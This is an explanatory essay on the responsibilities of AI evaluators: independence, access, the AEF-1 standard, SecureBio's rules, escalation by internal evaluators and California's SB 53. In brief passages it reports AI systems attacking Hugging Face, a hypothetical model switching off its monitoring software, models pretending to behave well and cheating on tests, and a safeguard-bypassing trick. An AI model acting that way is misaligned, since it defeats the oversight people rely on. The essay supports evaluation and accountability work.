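# Responsibilities and conduct standards for AI evaluators

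## Who evaluates AI systems, and why does their conduct matter?

AI evaluators are people and organisations that test AI systems or check developers' claims about their safety. A government, a business customer, an insurer or the developer's own board may then use the findings to decide whether to trust a system. Most of the debate about how evaluators should behave concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these systems and keep much of what they know about them private.

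### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation is a planned test or review that produces evidence. For example, to find out whether a model can break into computer networks, an evaluator might build twenty practice networks, give the model hacking tools and a fixed computing budget, let it attack each network several times, and count how many it breaks into. If the model gets into eleven, the result applies only to that model with those tools and that budget. With better tools, it might have got into fifteen. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the harm a system could do.

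In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, and any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the report alongside non-public material from Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though this does not show that the risk was high. In its review of Anthropic's next report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

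An audit differs from both because the auditor checks against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. Eleven networks out of twenty can be an audit finding only after someone has set how many are too many. For example, Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that nobody can audit the claim that hiring software is fair, but an auditor can check whether it selects applicants from different groups at rates within a set tolerance.

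A claims review comes closer to an audit because the claims give the reviewer something definite to check, though no accepted rule fixes how much evidence a claim of "very low" risk needs. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, but they count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. (Three of the paper's many authors work at METR.) Accountants are more careful with these terms. Their standards board, the IAASB, tells practitioners not to misuse the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" when they report on other kinds of work. This instruction appears in the framework that accompanies *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work outside historical financial statements. AI evaluators don't use the words as consistently,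 so a reader learns more from looking for the criteria than from the title of the report.

### The kinds of evaluator, and who controls their work

Internal teams work for the developer, which controls their access, their pay and what outsiders can read of their work. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA judged internal evaluation more mature and robust than independent evaluation at the time, and noted that internal teams have ready access to the relevant material. The agency still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because companies often keep the results private and may judge their own systems less strictly than outside evaluators would. Brundage and colleagues add that safety teams can face pressure to narrow a test or sign it off early to meet a launch date.

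Some evaluators are paid contractors who test AI systems for a client. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a US defence and technology contractor, is one of many companies that do this. The client decides what the contractor can access, and the output of consulting work generally serves only the client. If the client is the developer, the contractor has a commercial reason to please the company it is judging, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for such contracts can drift into rubber-stamping. A contractor testing a chatbot for a bank that wants to buy it does not have this incentive, but will usually see no more of the system than the bank does.

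Invited nonprofits, such as METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, can examine non-public systems or documents only when a developer grants access. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers, while the field as a whole relies on a mixture of philanthropy and company payments. What evaluators can publish depends on the contract, and the terms can differ considerably even between the same two parties. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October, Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR described a narrower right for the automated R&D review two weeks later. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers that it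 had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

Government institutes evaluate AI systems with public money. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, operates on much less. Both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Public funding does not give them a right to access developers' models, and developers have mostly taken part voluntarily, under confidential agreements that also determine what the evaluator may publish. Governments have reported little of this work, though the UK has reported rather more than others.

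Some researchers test public products without asking the developer. A university or a grant usually pays them, and they need nobody's approval to publish. Their weakness is access, since they see only what any customer sees and the developer can close their accounts. The law may not protect them either. At the workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law should explicitly protect tests for bias, discrimination and harmful output, as it already protects software security testing. Outsiders are better placed to answer some questions. To test how well a company catches abusive customers, for example, a researcher has to look like an ordinary customer, because special treatment would spoil the test.

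### How outside evaluation grew

At first, developers decided which outside evaluators could have access to their systems, and when. In October 2024 OpenAI's Lama Ahmad described three kinds of outside work to Stanford HAI's workshop: red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find new risks; assessments by specialists such as government safety institutes; and independent research with company support. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), evaluators often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, and rarely had more than a few weeks with it. Nine national governments and the European Commission formed a network of safety institutes in 2024. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended third-party evaluation and legal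 protection for evaluators, under the motto "trust but verify". In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. There were probably a few hundred specialist evaluators at that point.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a single risk assessment, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote that it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. Then OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. The details alarmed the field, and in September the heads of several developers promised to bring evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in mid-October,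 announced that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said the terms fell well short of what OpenAI had promised.

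### Why readers have to take results on trust

Readers who doubt METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check it for themselves. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it, so readers are relying on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

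Tests on public products are only slightly easier to repeat. Evaluators often use private prompts or specialist graders, and small differences in settings can change a score. Developers also update models during an evaluation, or swap in weaker versions when their servers are busy, without telling anyone.

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues accept that such reasons exist, but think they explain only part of the present secrecy. Even on their view, some evidence has to stay private, so an evaluator has to examine it for the reader.

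An evaluator may need the same developer's cooperation next year. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lead an organisation to lose access to future models. There is one encouraging case so far. METR said publicly in May that Anthropic's report did not support its conclusion, and by October Anthropic was giving METR more access than before. But this case involves only one developer, which had just promised stronger outside scrutiny. The pressure also might not be visible, because readers cannot tell from a published sentence whether the evaluator softened it. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary transparency was good but depended on their goodwill, which Papadatos did not consider sufficient.

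Rules of conduct are meant to give readers reasons to trust evaluators without relying on their goodwill, and most support independence, competence or transparency. Independence is freedom from ties and pressures that could bias an evaluator's conclusions, or reasonably appear to. Competence is the ability to produce sound evidence on the question at hand and to notice when a test has gone wrong, for instance because a model was only pretending to behave well. Transparency is openness about methods, findings, access and the terms of the work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks evaluators to disclose all of these.

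### Five roles that other fields keep apart

Accountants have long dealt with a similar problem. ISAE 3000, their standard for subjects other than company accounts, divides the work among five roles. The table applies these roles to METR's October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, and to a researcher who tests a public chatbot without asking permission.

| Role | What the party does | METR's October review | Uninvited test |
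|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | Anthropic | The developer |
| Measurer or evaluator | Measures it against criteria | Anthropic, which wrote the risk report | The researcher |
| Engaging party | Agrees the terms of the work | Anthropic | The researcher, in effect |
| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and states a conclusion | METR | The researcher |
| Intended users | Make decisions using the result | The public, governments, Anthropic itself | The public |

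In the standard, "evaluator" means whoever does the measuring, but an AI evaluator may be the measurer, the practitioner or both. The main rule is that the practitioner cannot also be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user.

Anthropic's three entries in the third column are ordinary, though they look bad. The IAASB gives the example of a company that hires a practitioner to check its own sustainability report. The veto is harder to reconcile with the scheme, because the practitioner has sole responsibility for the conclusion, yet the engaging party could have stopped the intended users from reading it.

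In a capability test, the evaluator typically chooses what to measure, runs the test and explains what the score means, and so acts as both measurer and practitioner. The standard permits this, calling it "direct engagement", but the criteria must still be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and users must be able to see them. Brown notes that in AI, practitioners mostly have to develop criteria for each job because few established ones exist. The same organisation may therefore decide what counts as dangerous, test for it and report the result.

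Internal teams are part of the responsible party, so they can measure a system but cannot give assurance about it. A government institute that tests a model for its own government comes close to being both practitioner and user. Uninvited researchers break the rule outright because they appoint themselves, although no developer can edit what they write. The five roles help identify who might pressure whom, but they are much less useful for judging whether a finding is true.

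Brown, who writes for the audit firm BABL AI and so has a stake in this, thinks the AI field should adopt this structure instead of inventing its own, and work on the missing criteria. Brown seems right about the roles. Brown concedes that the standard leaves technical questions open, such as how many test runs are enough when a system can answer the same prompt differently each time.

The intended users are the easiest party to overlook. Developers sometimes mention outside testing in a system card, the document they publish alongside a new model, without naming the testers or describing what they did. IAASB's rules require a report meant only for the responsible party to state that its use is restricted to that party. Mentioning unnamed outside experts in a system card has roughly the opposite effect, because it encourages the public to rely on a report it cannot read.

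## What duties does an evaluator owe, and to whom?

An evaluator usually has an agreement with one party and writes for several others. The system being evaluated may also affect people who never hear about the evaluation, such as job applicants whose CVs it ranks. AI evaluators have no agreed list of duties to these people, but their own rules, older professional codes and recent proposals overlap considerably.

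### Eight duties, and how evaluators can break them

Honesty about results means reporting what the tests found, including findings that embarrass the client or the evaluator. An evaluator who tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons with five sets of prompts and publishes only the lowest score misleads readers, even though the score is accurate. Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, evaluators write down their plan before they test and justify any departure from it, which makes selective reporting easier to spot.

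The competence an evaluator needs depends on the question. A company that is good at testing chatbots for offensive language would breach its duty of competence if it took on a virology test without a virologist to judge the answers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that official approval of an evaluator should cover only defined kinds of work. Approval to test AI tutors in classrooms would not extend to testing an AI's hacking skills.

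Even skilled evaluators can be careless. Careful testing includes checking that the model is the right version, its tools work and the grading is correct. For example, a faulty script might cut off a model's answers after 300 words, and an evaluator who never reads the answers might record the resulting failures as a lack of ability. The developer could then release a dangerous model.

An impartial evaluator does not start with a preferred finding. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators have views about AI but expect them to keep those views from deciding the result. An evaluator who wants the contract renewed may read an ambiguous result as reassuring, and one who campaigns about AI risk may read the same result as alarming. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore forbid both extra pay for finding more failures and pay that depends on a favourable result.

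Confidentiality covers the developer's trade secrets, unreleased products and security details. An employee of the evaluator who told a friend at an investment fund that an unreleased model had performed badly would clearly be breaching it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual protections, including non-disclosure agreements, restrictions on taking copies off site, and rules for storing and deleting notes. It also warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes can undermine the assessment.

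Evaluators must also disclose the limits of their work. According to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), an evaluator should state the purpose of a test and the kind of use it represents, since a typical user and a malicious specialist may get very different results from the same model. An evaluator who tried a few hundred ordinary medical questions in English and then called the model safe for hospitals would breach this duty. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information.

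An evaluator's duty to correct errors continues after publication. If it discovers in March that a grading mistake doubled a score it published in January, it should correct the report even if the developer has since released a newer model, because some customers will still be using the old model and other researchers may be citing the score.

Finally, the tests themselves can do harm, and evaluators owe the public a duty to prevent it. If an evaluator gives a hacking agent an open internet connection, the agent may attack a stranger's server. Publishing the exact prompts that made a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus would also breach this duty, even if the evaluator meant to be transparent.

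### Who can hold an evaluator to these duties?

The parties have very different means of responding when an evaluator lets them down.

| Party | What the evaluator mainly owes it | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Confidentiality, competent and impartial testing, a chance to point out errors | Sue under the contract, or refuse access next time |
| Government | Honest findings and prompt warning of serious danger | Stop using the evaluator, or penalise it where the law allows |
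| Business customers | Results that apply to the product and use they have in mind | Ignore the evaluator's work, or sue if they hired it |
| The public | Honest results, with limits, ties and corrections in the open | Criticise the evaluator |
| People the system affects | Attention to the harms they face, and no harm from the tests | Very little, because they seldom know of the evaluation |

The developer can quickly and easily punish an evaluator who breaches confidentiality, but nobody has comparable power over one who ignores harms to job applicants. Evaluators therefore have a practical reason to take some duties more seriously than others, even if all the duties are formally of equal importance.

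Kalkar and colleagues think the field is already leaning too far towards developers. They reviewed American laws and bills on independent verification organisations, which a government would license to check AI systems, and found that the laws and bills mostly concern frontier developers and catastrophic risks. In their view, lawmakers have confused whom to evaluate with whose decisions the evidence should support. For example, if a company builds a classroom tutor on a frontier model, schools, teachers and parents need findings about the tutor as pupils use it. A test of the underlying model before its release cannot show whether pupils learn less or whether the tutor works for a disabled child.

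Two of the paper's four authors organise a project that tests AI in real-world use, so they would benefit from more funding for this kind of work. The argument still seems right to me where customers are concerned, because they decide whether to use a product in a given setting.

There is still a strong case for assigning the few available specialists to catastrophic risks, because a school can test an AI tutor itself but cannot test a frontier model before its release. Attendees at a meeting described by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, noted that evaluators have limited money, people and time, and left open which measurements should come first.

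### When duties collide

The same attendees saw a tension between being open about methods and making it harder for others to reproduce a dangerous capability. Confidentiality can also conflict with honesty towards the public, and a tight deadline can make it hard to work carefully. The hardest case combines several of these conflicts.

Suppose an evaluator is testing a model that the developer plans to release on Friday. On Monday the evaluator finds a simple trick that gets past the safeguards and makes the model give accurate help with growing a dangerous virus. The contract forbids the evaluator from discussing its findings with anyone except the developer.

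The evaluator should first confirm that the finding is real. A second specialist can repeat the test on a fresh copy of the model and check whether the instructions would work. This should take hours, not weeks, because even a perfect report would be too late on Saturday.

The evaluator should then write to someone at the developer who has the power to delay the release. Confidentiality doesn't prevent this, since the developer is entitled to the information. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators describe the problem and the evidence that would show the developer had fixed it. If the developer delays the release and repairs the safeguards, the evaluator can repeat the test and check that the repair has not caused new problems, and many cases should need no further action.

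But the developer might decide that its other safeguards are good enough and go ahead. The evaluator could then put its objection in writing, refuse to let the developer cite its work as reassurance, and ask for permission to inform a government institute. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, an oversight body would receive the full report, and a regulator could see it when the developer needed to take corrective action. The public would get a shorter statement without the confidential information. Most of the proposed bodies do not exist yet, so for now the evaluator depends heavily on its contract.

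If the developer refuses permission, the evaluator must choose between keeping its promise and breaking it. There are good reasons to keep it. The evaluator may not know about all the safeguards, other developers may share less with evaluators in future if it breaks the promise, and a public warning could lead attackers to the trick. But the harm could be irreversible, and the people at risk never agreed to the secrecy. Lawyers have long faced a similar choice, and the American Bar Association's model rules allow them to reveal a client's confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

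A similar exception would make sense for evaluators if they go to a public authority instead of the press, reveal only what that authority needs, and give the developer a chance to act first. But an ethical exception might not protect them in court. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the agreement between evaluator and developer cover both legal protection and how information is handled. Before testing starts, an evaluator could ask for a named government contact, a deadline for the developer to respond to urgent findings, and the right to say publicly that it objected to a release. If the developer refuses all three, the evaluator has good reason to turn down the job.

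### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

*AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* is the closest thing AI evaluators have to a shared code. Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster and others wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, and version 1 is dated 4 December 2025. Transluce, the nonprofit research lab that founded and chairs the Forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist.

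In a highly critical review, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) notes that the document is about 19 pages long and has 39 references, nearly all of them about AI and roughly a third to the Forum's own work. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which takes up about a page and draws on a long history of industry influence over medical research.

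The checklist turns the standard into questions about a particular evaluation, such as whether anyone working on it also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Readers can compare the answers across reports, but an evaluator can answer every question truthfully and still have a tie that none of them covers, which is Bak-Coleman's main complaint.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has adopted it for all its model assessments. METR completed the checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report* and for its autumn assessment of Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) counts twelve member organisations in the Forum. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) uses AEF-1 to study other people's evaluations, including African evaluations and joint tests between countries. It notes that AEF-1 fits some of these projects imperfectly because the Forum designed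 it for outside evaluations of developers' systems.

### How SecureBio turned the standard into working rules

SecureBio tests whether AI models could help someone cause a biological disaster, often before release. Its published principles follow AEF-1's five headings and explain what its staff do under each.

| AEF-1 heading | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Test a version close to the one the public will use, and request another without safety filters or safety training. Tell readers if the access was inadequate. |
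| Conflicts of interest | Ask some companies to cover costs and take no money for other work. Disclose the funding, and never let it depend on results. |
| Analytic autonomy | Choose the methods and control the analysis and writing of its public reports. |
| Transparent methods and results | Report the tests, tools, settings and model versions, and the period of access. |
| Sensitive information | Withhold hazardous details and protected intellectual property, but never hide a bad result at a developer's request. |

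SecureBio adds several practices of its own, mostly to keep its tests useful. If a model has seen the questions during training, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. SecureBio therefore keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the others. If a model scored 80% on the shared tasks and 50% on equally difficult private ones, there would be reason to suspect that it had seen the shared ones during training. SecureBio also puts canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters, in its test files to make leaks easier to detect.

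Developers may not train on any of the tests. When SecureBio runs a test for them, they receive only summary scores, not the solutions, so they can't work out which tasks to practise. This protects the public from inflated claims of safety, but it makes it harder for developers to challenge a grading mistake or find the cause of a failure. They have to rely on SecureBio to be careful, much as the public does.

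SecureBio also reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate. When publication is appropriate, it issues its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It publishes corrections when it finds a mistake or changes its mind, and promises to keep a dated log of changes to its principles.

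These are among the most concrete rules that any AI evaluator has published, though SecureBio decides for itself when a report is appropriate and whether it has kept its promises. The principles also include no procedure for cases where a developer refuses to address an urgent danger.

### What older codes add

The American Evaluation Association represents people who evaluate things like school programmes and public health campaigns. It adopted its *Guiding Principles for Evaluators* in 1994 and revised them in 2018. The five principles are systematic inquiry, competence, integrity, respect for people, and common good and equity.

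Three of these have no counterpart among AEF-1's headings. AEF-1 covers the conditions an evaluator works under, so an incompetent evaluator with good access and no conflicts of interest could satisfy most of it. Respect for people includes ensuring that people who provide data or take risks do so willingly, and listening to groups that evaluations usually leave out. In AI evaluation, this would protect the workers who read hundreds of violent or sexual outputs to grade a model, and the people whose records end up in a test. Under the principle of common good and equity, evaluators should balance the client's interests against everyone else's. An evaluator of hiring software who followed this principle would talk to job applicants before deciding what to measure.

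ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI systems, has a code of ethics for the auditors it certifies through courses and exams. The code applies to auditors personally, so they have the same obligations on every job, whereas AEF-1 deals with one evaluation at a time. ForHumanity also separates auditing from advice so that auditors do not judge systems they helped to fix.

AEF-1 is more useful for problems specific to frontier AI, such as access to a model without its safety filters. The American Evaluation Association's principles are also guidance, with no licensing system behind them. An evaluator could sensibly use AEF-1 to negotiate with a developer and the older codes to decide what it owes everyone else.

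### Should AI evaluation become a profession?

Doctors and lawyers have to pass exams, and a professional body can stop them from practising. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) examined whether AI assurance, which includes auditing and other ways of checking AI systems, should develop similarly. Their research was for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit. They interviewed 15 people who worked in auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or training.

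The interviewees broadly agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk. A trustworthy certificate would help buyers who cannot judge these skills. Professional discipline could also help the people with the least power over evaluators, since members of the public could complain to a professional body without a contract with anyone.

Kalkar and colleagues favour certification. In the scheme they describe, evaluators would take practical tests like those that forensic laboratories use, some of them disguised as ordinary cases. An oversight body would also review completed evaluations. An organisation would have a deadline to correct minor problems, and if it had reached an unsupported conclusion, it would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it could stop receiving new assignments and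 eventually lose its official status.

The interviewees in *Going pro?* were less confident that certificates would improve the work. They disagreed about who should issue them and how to put the three kinds of expertise into practice. Some thought technical standards narrow what practitioners look for, while others welcomed the consistency. Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is not a "silver bullet". Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, but the interviewees disagreed about basic questions that any exam board would have to settle.

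The pace of AI development also makes it difficult to certify evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a privacy credential that professionals renew every two years, and report that leading AI developers release a new model about every two months. At that rate, an evaluator could pass an exam and see a dozen releases from one company before the next exam. An exam on general skills, such as designing a fair test, would stay relevant longer than one on current methods.

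Someone would also have to write the exam, and qualified evaluators are few. Many share friends, former employers and ideas about risk with the staff of frontier developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that this closeness could produce a monoculture, and that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Compulsory licences might make the monoculture worse by excluding uninvited researchers, who often come from other fields.

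Groves and colleagues recommend certification tracks for different specialisms, along with strong professional norms and an ethical culture. The norms could come first, because evaluators can already agree that hiding a bad result is misconduct, even though they do not yet agree on the best way to measure many dangerous capabilities. A professional body could start by investigating complaints of such misconduct, and add exams for particular specialisms once they have reliable methods.

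## What do evaluators employed by the developer owe?

Outside evaluators depend heavily on work by the developer's own staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, for example, it checked arguments that Anthropic employees had written. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) treats this reliance as normal and suggests that internal assessments could be one of the main things independent evaluators check, if companies give them access.

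Internal evaluators also start earlier, because they can test a model during training, when the developer can still change the training data. If they find that a half-trained model has learned to cheat on its tests, the developer can retrain it. If an outsider finds the same problem a week before launch, the developer has to choose between delaying the launch and patching the model.

In a 2023 policy framework that NTIA quotes, the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC warned that systems built mainly on companies auditing themselves appear strong but tend to empower industry leaders and weaken regulators. That is a good reason not to rely on internal evaluation alone. NTIA recommended a mixture of internal and independent evaluation.

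### Duties that stay the same

An evaluator employed by the developer owes the same competence and honesty about results as an outside evaluator. If a model helped novices with a step in making a nerve agent in three trials out of ten, the evaluator needs to tell the people deciding on the release about all ten, even if the launch is a week away.

Internal evaluators need to keep especially good records, because a finding may pass through several people before the public reads about it. "We found no way to do this in 40 hours with basic tools" can easily become "the model cannot do this". An evaluator should therefore save the model version, prompts, settings and raw answers, including those from failed runs, and check the final wording against them. Colleagues or outside reviewers can then repeat the analysis.

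SecureBio can issue its own statement alongside a developer's, but an employee usually needs the company's permission to publish. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (2025). Internal evaluators can't promise to tell the public everything they find, but they can refuse to put their names to a public claim that their evidence contradicts.

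### What can stand in for financial independence

An outside evaluator such as METR can turn down a developer's money, but an employee depends on that money for a living and may also own shares that a successful launch would make more valuable. The developer cannot remove this conflict of interest, but it can make it harder for anyone who favors a launch to punish or ignore the evaluators.

The usual first step is to separate the evaluators' reporting line from the product team, so that they do not bring bad news to the person who sets their bonuses. Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a company has done this. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved the work into existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks,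 and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since specialists can work in ordinary research teams and still answer to a safety executive. It would be more useful to know who sets their pay and who can overrule Jain.

A head of safety is still an executive, so evaluators also need direct access to the board. OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise its full board. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the committee now has the final say on safety decisions. But staff also need to be able to contact such a committee safely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said its HR department had issued an official warning over a security memo that Aschenbrenner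 shared with the board. According to Aschenbrenner, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), OpenAI later said the memo was why it chose dismissal over another warning. This is only Aschenbrenner's account, but an employee who believed it would hesitate to write to the board.

Evaluators need a budget that executives cannot quietly cut. A team with enough computing power for only ten attempts at a task may miss an ability that would appear in a hundred. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, said on resigning in 2024 that the company had starved the team of resources and broken its public promises of computing power, as Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) recounts. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern across Meta, Google and OpenAI in which executives lose interest in a safety team, its funding shrinks, some of its members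 speak out, and the company reorganises it out of existence. A journalist chose these examples, so they don't show how often this happens. A board could reduce the risk by approving the team's staff and computing budget each year and requiring executives to ask before cutting it.

Putting dissent in writing takes very little effort. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews it and answers in writing, and the employee can appeal. An AI developer could attach such objections to the file for each release. The person who approved the release could not later claim ignorance of them, and an outside evaluator could ask to see the file.

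Many large companies, especially banks, also use what the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the Three Lines Model. At an AI developer, the first line would be the teams that build and release models and manage the risks day to day. The second line, risk and safety staff, would set limits, run tests and challenge the product teams. The third line, internal audit, would check whether both groups had done their jobs and report to the board. Most internal evaluators belong in the second line, though some work in the research teams whose models they test.

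An internal auditor might choose a recent release and check that the developer ran the required tests on the version customers received, that the system card matched the results, and that someone answered every objection. The auditor would not normally repeat a test, such as one of biological knowledge. This audit would catch a skipped test, but probably not a badly designed one unless the auditor understood machine learning. Like the evaluators, internal auditors are employees of the developer.

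### When a release decision ignores a finding

Suppose an internal evaluator finds that a new model can switch off the software that monitors it. The product team plans to release the model anyway. The evaluator could take these steps:

1. **Confirm and record the finding.** Ask a colleague to repeat the test, and save the evidence on company systems. Copying it to a personal account could give the company a legitimate reason to dismiss the evaluator.
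2. **Tell the person who decides on the release.** Ask for something specific, such as a two-week delay or a release without the feature that causes the problem, and request a written answer. There may be a good one, such as a second monitor that the model cannot reach.
3. **Object in writing.** If the answer does not deal with the evidence, explain why, and cite any part of the company's safety framework that the release would breach. Refuse to approve a system card that leaves out the finding.
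4. **Go over the decision-maker's head.** This usually means the head of safety and then the board or its safety committee. An evaluator who fears retaliation can use an anonymous channel if the company has one.
5. **Consult an independent lawyer.** The company's lawyers represent the company. An outside lawyer can explain which disclosures the law protects before any information leaves the building.
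6. **Report to a public authority.** Include what the authority needs to understand the danger, and leave out unrelated trade secrets.

Most disagreements should end at the second or third step, because a developer can reasonably accept some risks that an evaluator would not. If the danger is severe and the release is hours away, the evaluator may have to skip some steps. California's law does not require employees to complain internally before they go to the state.

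### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers, or using contracts that stop them from reporting. The table shows the extent of these protections as enacted.

| | Protected | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Contractors, outside evaluators and employees in other roles |
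| What they report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Most other harms, such as bias or damage to users' mental health |
| Whom they tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role with power to investigate or fix the problem | Journalists, the public and independent evaluators such as METR |

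The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, so an honest mistake does not automatically remove the protection. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

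SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, roughly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who only thinks the company's safety argument is weak may struggle to show a specific danger of that size. Reporting a breach of the law itself may be easier, for example if a large developer skipped a test it had promised in its published safety framework.

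Many serious disputes would fall outside the law. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired a top safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired the executive for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation the executive called "absolutely false". Whoever is right, an objection to erotica would probably not qualify under SB 53. Other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct more generally, but an unwise release is not necessarily illegal.

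### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, and Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

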